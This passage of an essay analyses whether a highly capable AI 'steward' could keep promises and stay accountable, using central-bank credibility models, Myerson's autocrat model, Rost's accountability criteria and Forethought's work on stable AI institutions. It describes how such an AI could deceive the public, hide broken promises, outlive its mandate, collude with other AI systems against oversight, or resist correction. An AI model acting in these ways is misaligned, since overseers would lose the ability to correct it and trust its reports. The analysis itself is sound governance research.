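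Suppose people notice a breach only some of the time, and otherwise blame the extra inflation on a bad harvest. A benevolent steward with δ = 0.9 still gains 8 by breaking its promise, but it now loses 72 only if people notice. It will keep the promise if they notice at least one breach in nine. If it can explain away nineteen breaches in twenty, its expected loss is only 3.6, so it will break the promise.

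The benevolent steward would be deceiving the public for the public's benefit, since in this model the public gains from surprise inflation. Fischer's dissembling government also had a kind motive for deceiving people. A steward that compiled the price statistics, or understood the economy much better than anyone who might check on it, would be well placed to succeed.

People also have to be able to respond. If the steward set everyone's wages, it could set them each year as though inflation would be zero and then deliver 4 per cent. People would see this but could do nothing about it. The formula gives a gain of 8 every year, because employment is higher. Workers whose pay had lost 4 per cent of its value might disagree that this was a gain, but the steward alone would decide whose view counted.

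The steward might go further and run the farms and factories itself. People's expectations would then have no effect on output, and b would fall to zero. Halving b cuts both the gain from breaking a promise and the yearly cost of distrust to a quarter, and at zero both disappear. The steward would no longer be tempted to surprise people, because they would do nothing in advance that it could exploit.

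That would solve the time inconsistency problem Kydland and Prescott described, but it would leave people with nothing to bargain with. If the steward wanted something they didn't, they could predict what it would do but not stop it. Pettit objects to such uncontrolled power even in a kind master.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, finds a similar condition for human rulers. In his model a ruler needs captains to defeat challengers, and promises them a share of his income. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep it all. Write R for his yearly income, w for what he has promised his captains, λ for the number of challengers who appear in an average year, p for his chance of beating each one with the captains' help, and r for the rate at which he discounts the future. If he keeps his promise, his position is worth

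(R − w)/(r + λ − λp)

If the ruler cheats and all his captains hear about it and desert him, he keeps his whole income until the next challenger arrives and then loses. Cheating is worth R/(r + λ), where R is his income, r is the discount rate and λ is the rate at which challengers arrive. Suppose he receives 100 a year, owes his captains 30, faces a challenger every five years on average, has an even chance of winning with their support, and discounts at 5 per cent. Keeping his promise is worth about 467 and cheating is worth 400, so he pays. If no challenger will ever come, paying is worth 1,400 and cheating is worth 2,000, so he cheats.

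Forethought's paper describes how a regime could reach that second position. Many states have fallen because soldiers or security forces turned against them or stood aside. A regime that gave those jobs to AI systems sharing its goals would no longer face this danger, and with a large enough advantage in power it could also survive a revolt by everyone else. A steward could do the same on its own behalf.

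Captains in Myerson's model also have to be able to talk to one another. An absolute ruler deals with each supporter separately, so the others don't find out when he cheats one, and they keep fighting for him. Myerson shows that such a ruler would be better off giving up some of his freedom and gathering his supporters in a court, where they could learn of a breach and bring him down, because he could then attract more of them. A steward that dealt with each person privately could likewise break its promise to one without the others finding out.

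Myerson's ruler wants a court because he needs to recruit people. A steward, or the company building it, would have that reason to accept checks only as long as it needed other people's consent.

### How oversight fails all at once

Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three parts of accountability to explain why a more capable steward would be harder to watch. Transparency means others can see what an institution does and why. Answerability means it has to justify itself to some forum, and sanctions are the consequences if it performs badly. Central banks publish minutes, testify to legislatures and depend on politicians for appointments.

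The safeguards on a central bank can make up for weaknesses in one another. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still question the governor. Their staff economists can check whether inflation is on target, and politicians can eventually choose a different governor. This works because the overseers can judge the results for themselves.

If a steward far exceeded its overseers in every relevant field, they might be unable to follow its reasons or tell a good justification from a bad one. They wouldn't know when to impose a sanction, and even if they did, the steward might avoid it. Rost calls these "correlated failures" because following the reasons, judging the justification and imposing the sanction all depend on the same ability, so they fail together.

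This conclusion is strongest for broad powers. If a steward's only task were to keep inflation at 2 per cent, anyone who bought groceries could roughly judge the result without understanding the method. Rost accepts something like this and suggests restricting any such agent to areas where people can assess outcomes. But for tasks such as preventing wars, people might see the outcome without being able to tell whether the steward had caused it. A steward could also foresee how people would measure its performance and influence the measures. New Zealand's central bank had a little of that power because it estimated "underlying" inflation itself.

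Rost separates reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, as long as they received warnings about its limits. Its developer kept the workings secret, but disclosure would have solved that problem. Rost expects a steward's reasoning to be of the second kind, since its advantage would come from thinking in ways that humans can't. That may be too pessimistic, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who can't solve a difficult sudoku can still check a solution. It is unclear how many of a steward's decisions people could check in this way.

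### Is the verdict built into the test?

Rost judges the steward by six requirements taken mainly from democratic and republican theory, such as whether people can contest its decisions. A critic could say that an agent defined as far beyond human understanding was bound to fail tests that require humans to understand it.

Rost replies first that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while the COMPAS case partly fails on legitimacy. Rost argues that a rigged test would fail them all. The mixed results show that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any agent far more capable than its overseers could pass it.

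His second reply is better. He accepts that the theories assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and says the steward's failure exposes that assumption, which nobody had needed to state before. We can then ask whether each failure is the fault of the steward or the theory. The central bank comparison also doesn't depend entirely on democratic values, because even someone who cared only about results would need to know when the steward had broken a promise before punishing it.

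### A mandate that expires

The steward that Rost examines would have a defined task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and existing governments would keep every other power. Human institutions could suspend, replace or dissolve it, and its mandate would lapse unless they renewed it periodically. Rost doesn't propose building it, and finds that even this limited version has lasting defects on four of his six requirements.

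Periodic renewal has a clear advantage over an ordinary power of repeal because the arrangement ends unless it is renewed. Opponents only have to block renewal, as Andrew Jackson did with the Second Bank of the United States. But the Second Bank could not continue as a national bank without a charter. An AI steward might keep operating after its mandate expired, and someone would still have to stop it.

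The limits on the steward's mandate may also fail. Rost describes legislatures handing over more tasks because the steward does the first ones well, crises in which it exceeds its mandate and people approve afterwards, and tasks that overlap so much that nobody can say where the mandate ends. If a steward had run a country's electricity grid for twenty years and the engineers had retired, voting against renewal might mean months of blackouts. Legislators would renew the mandate every time, even in free and fair votes.

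One precaution would be to practice switching the steward off before anyone needs to. The Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* argues that the limits on the English Crown lasted after the Glorious Revolution because the previous king had lost his throne, which made the threat behind them credible. A legislature that regularly switched the steward off for a month, and had people run the grid in the meantime, would know that it could do without the steward. This would be expensive, and the steward would perform worse than it otherwise could. It would work only if the legislature began while the steward was still revocable.

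Rost also suggests having several AI systems check one another, which resembles Hurwicz's guards watching one another in a circle. This would give the steward something like peers, but the systems could collude, and people who couldn't follow one steward's reasoning would have difficulty detecting an agreement among several.

### Restraint without a device

An unrevocable steward would not necessarily behave badly. McCallum thought central bankers could refrain from surprise inflation without a law or contract, once they understood that its gains don't last. The Federal Reserve took most of the 1970s to learn this. A steward that understood economics better than any central banker could know it from the start, and would have no election tempting it to ignore the lesson.

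Rost similarly allows that a capable agent might work out for itself that it governs better when people trust it, and accept correction for that reason. This depends on trust remaining useful to the agent, and it might stop accepting correction once it could govern just as well without people's cooperation.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in a paper for Forethought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would let people build institutions that could pursue almost any chosen goal faithfully for millions of years. This is a different reason for optimism that promises can be kept, though the paper also treats the possibility as a danger.

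Human institutions drift because officials die, new ones think differently, and written instructions don't cover new cases. An AI institution could store its goal as a complete mind that can consider situations its founders never imagined and judge what they would have wanted. It could keep copies in many places and compare them to correct errors. If each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of an error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, it falls to about 1 in 100,000.

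Copying protects stored information, but a steward's goals might still change as it learns about the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose restarting an unaltered copy of the original to judge important decisions, and giving several copies the same evidence in different orders to see whether they agree. The institution could also frequently reset its working systems to a tested version. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, a cautious institution could avoid it, even if that meant giving up progress in philosophy.

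They are more confident about storing goals and fending off enemies than about giving AI the right goals and keeping them from drifting. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but don't claim to have ruled out every source of drift. They argue only that such institutions are feasible, and warn that one with bad values could be a permanent catastrophe.

### Is a stable goal a promise?

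People would have one less reason to doubt the promises of a steward that nobody would replace and whose goals never changed. In Stokey's model, people doubt a far-sighted government's promises because a short-sighted one might replace it.

But the government in Kydland and Prescott's argument never changes its aims either. If the steward's fixed goal were to do whatever was best for people at each moment, it would announce that it wouldn't build a levee, then build one once people had put houses on the floodplain. It would do this every time, however long it stayed in power, so people could safely predict that it would break its word.

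A stable goal supports a promise only if keeping promises is part of the goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could preserve goals such as always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted, or enforcing a ban on certain weapons. The ban is a rule, so other people can rely on it when they make plans. They can rely on the first goal in the same way only if the group would have wanted the steward to keep its word even when breaking it looked better.

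They suggest that AI could solve commitment problems between countries in this way. Countries that distrust one another could jointly design a system to pursue a compromise and give it the military power to enforce that compromise. The system would resemble the European Central Bank, except that the member states could not amend the treaty even if they all agreed.

A fixed rule that nobody can amend may do great harm when circumstances change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a system meant to guarantee a nuclear strike even if Soviet leaders were incapacitated. The threat of retaliation was believable because there would have been little chance to stop the system, but that also made a false alarm more dangerous.

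Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes. Voters could then change the steward's mandate because it was built to obey them. If that worked, the steward would be revocable, but only with its own cooperation. Rost sees three ways to secure that cooperation from a highly capable system. The steward might truly value accepting correction, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that. It might be built so that it cannot refuse, but nobody has demonstrated this for a system that capable. Or it might be too weak to refuse, which contradicts the assumption that it is highly capable.

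Other people would also need a way to know the steward's goals. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes two ways to assure people that a commitment will hold. One is to monitor whoever made it and penalise breaches, which fails here because nobody could penalise the steward. The other is a cryptographic proof, a mathematical check that lets outsiders confirm the commitment's integrity. Such a proof could show that the steward was still running the program its designers approved, but not what that program would do in an untested situation.

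A steward could make its promises more believable by giving something up. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that agents can sometimes commit themselves by destroying some of their own options. The steward could leave the power stations that supply its computers under human control, with no means of taking them back. Only a steward that meant to break its promises would lose much by this, so it would be evidence of the steward's intentions in a way that a good record or a solemn announcement isn't. This arrangement would give people the power that Myerson's captains have over their leader.

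The steward might have an honest reason to refuse to become revocable. Whoever controlled the power stations could then threaten to switch it off unless it broke its promises to everyone else, just as a government can threaten a central bank before an election. The steward would again be vulnerable to such threats, and people would again have to ask who was guarding the power stations.
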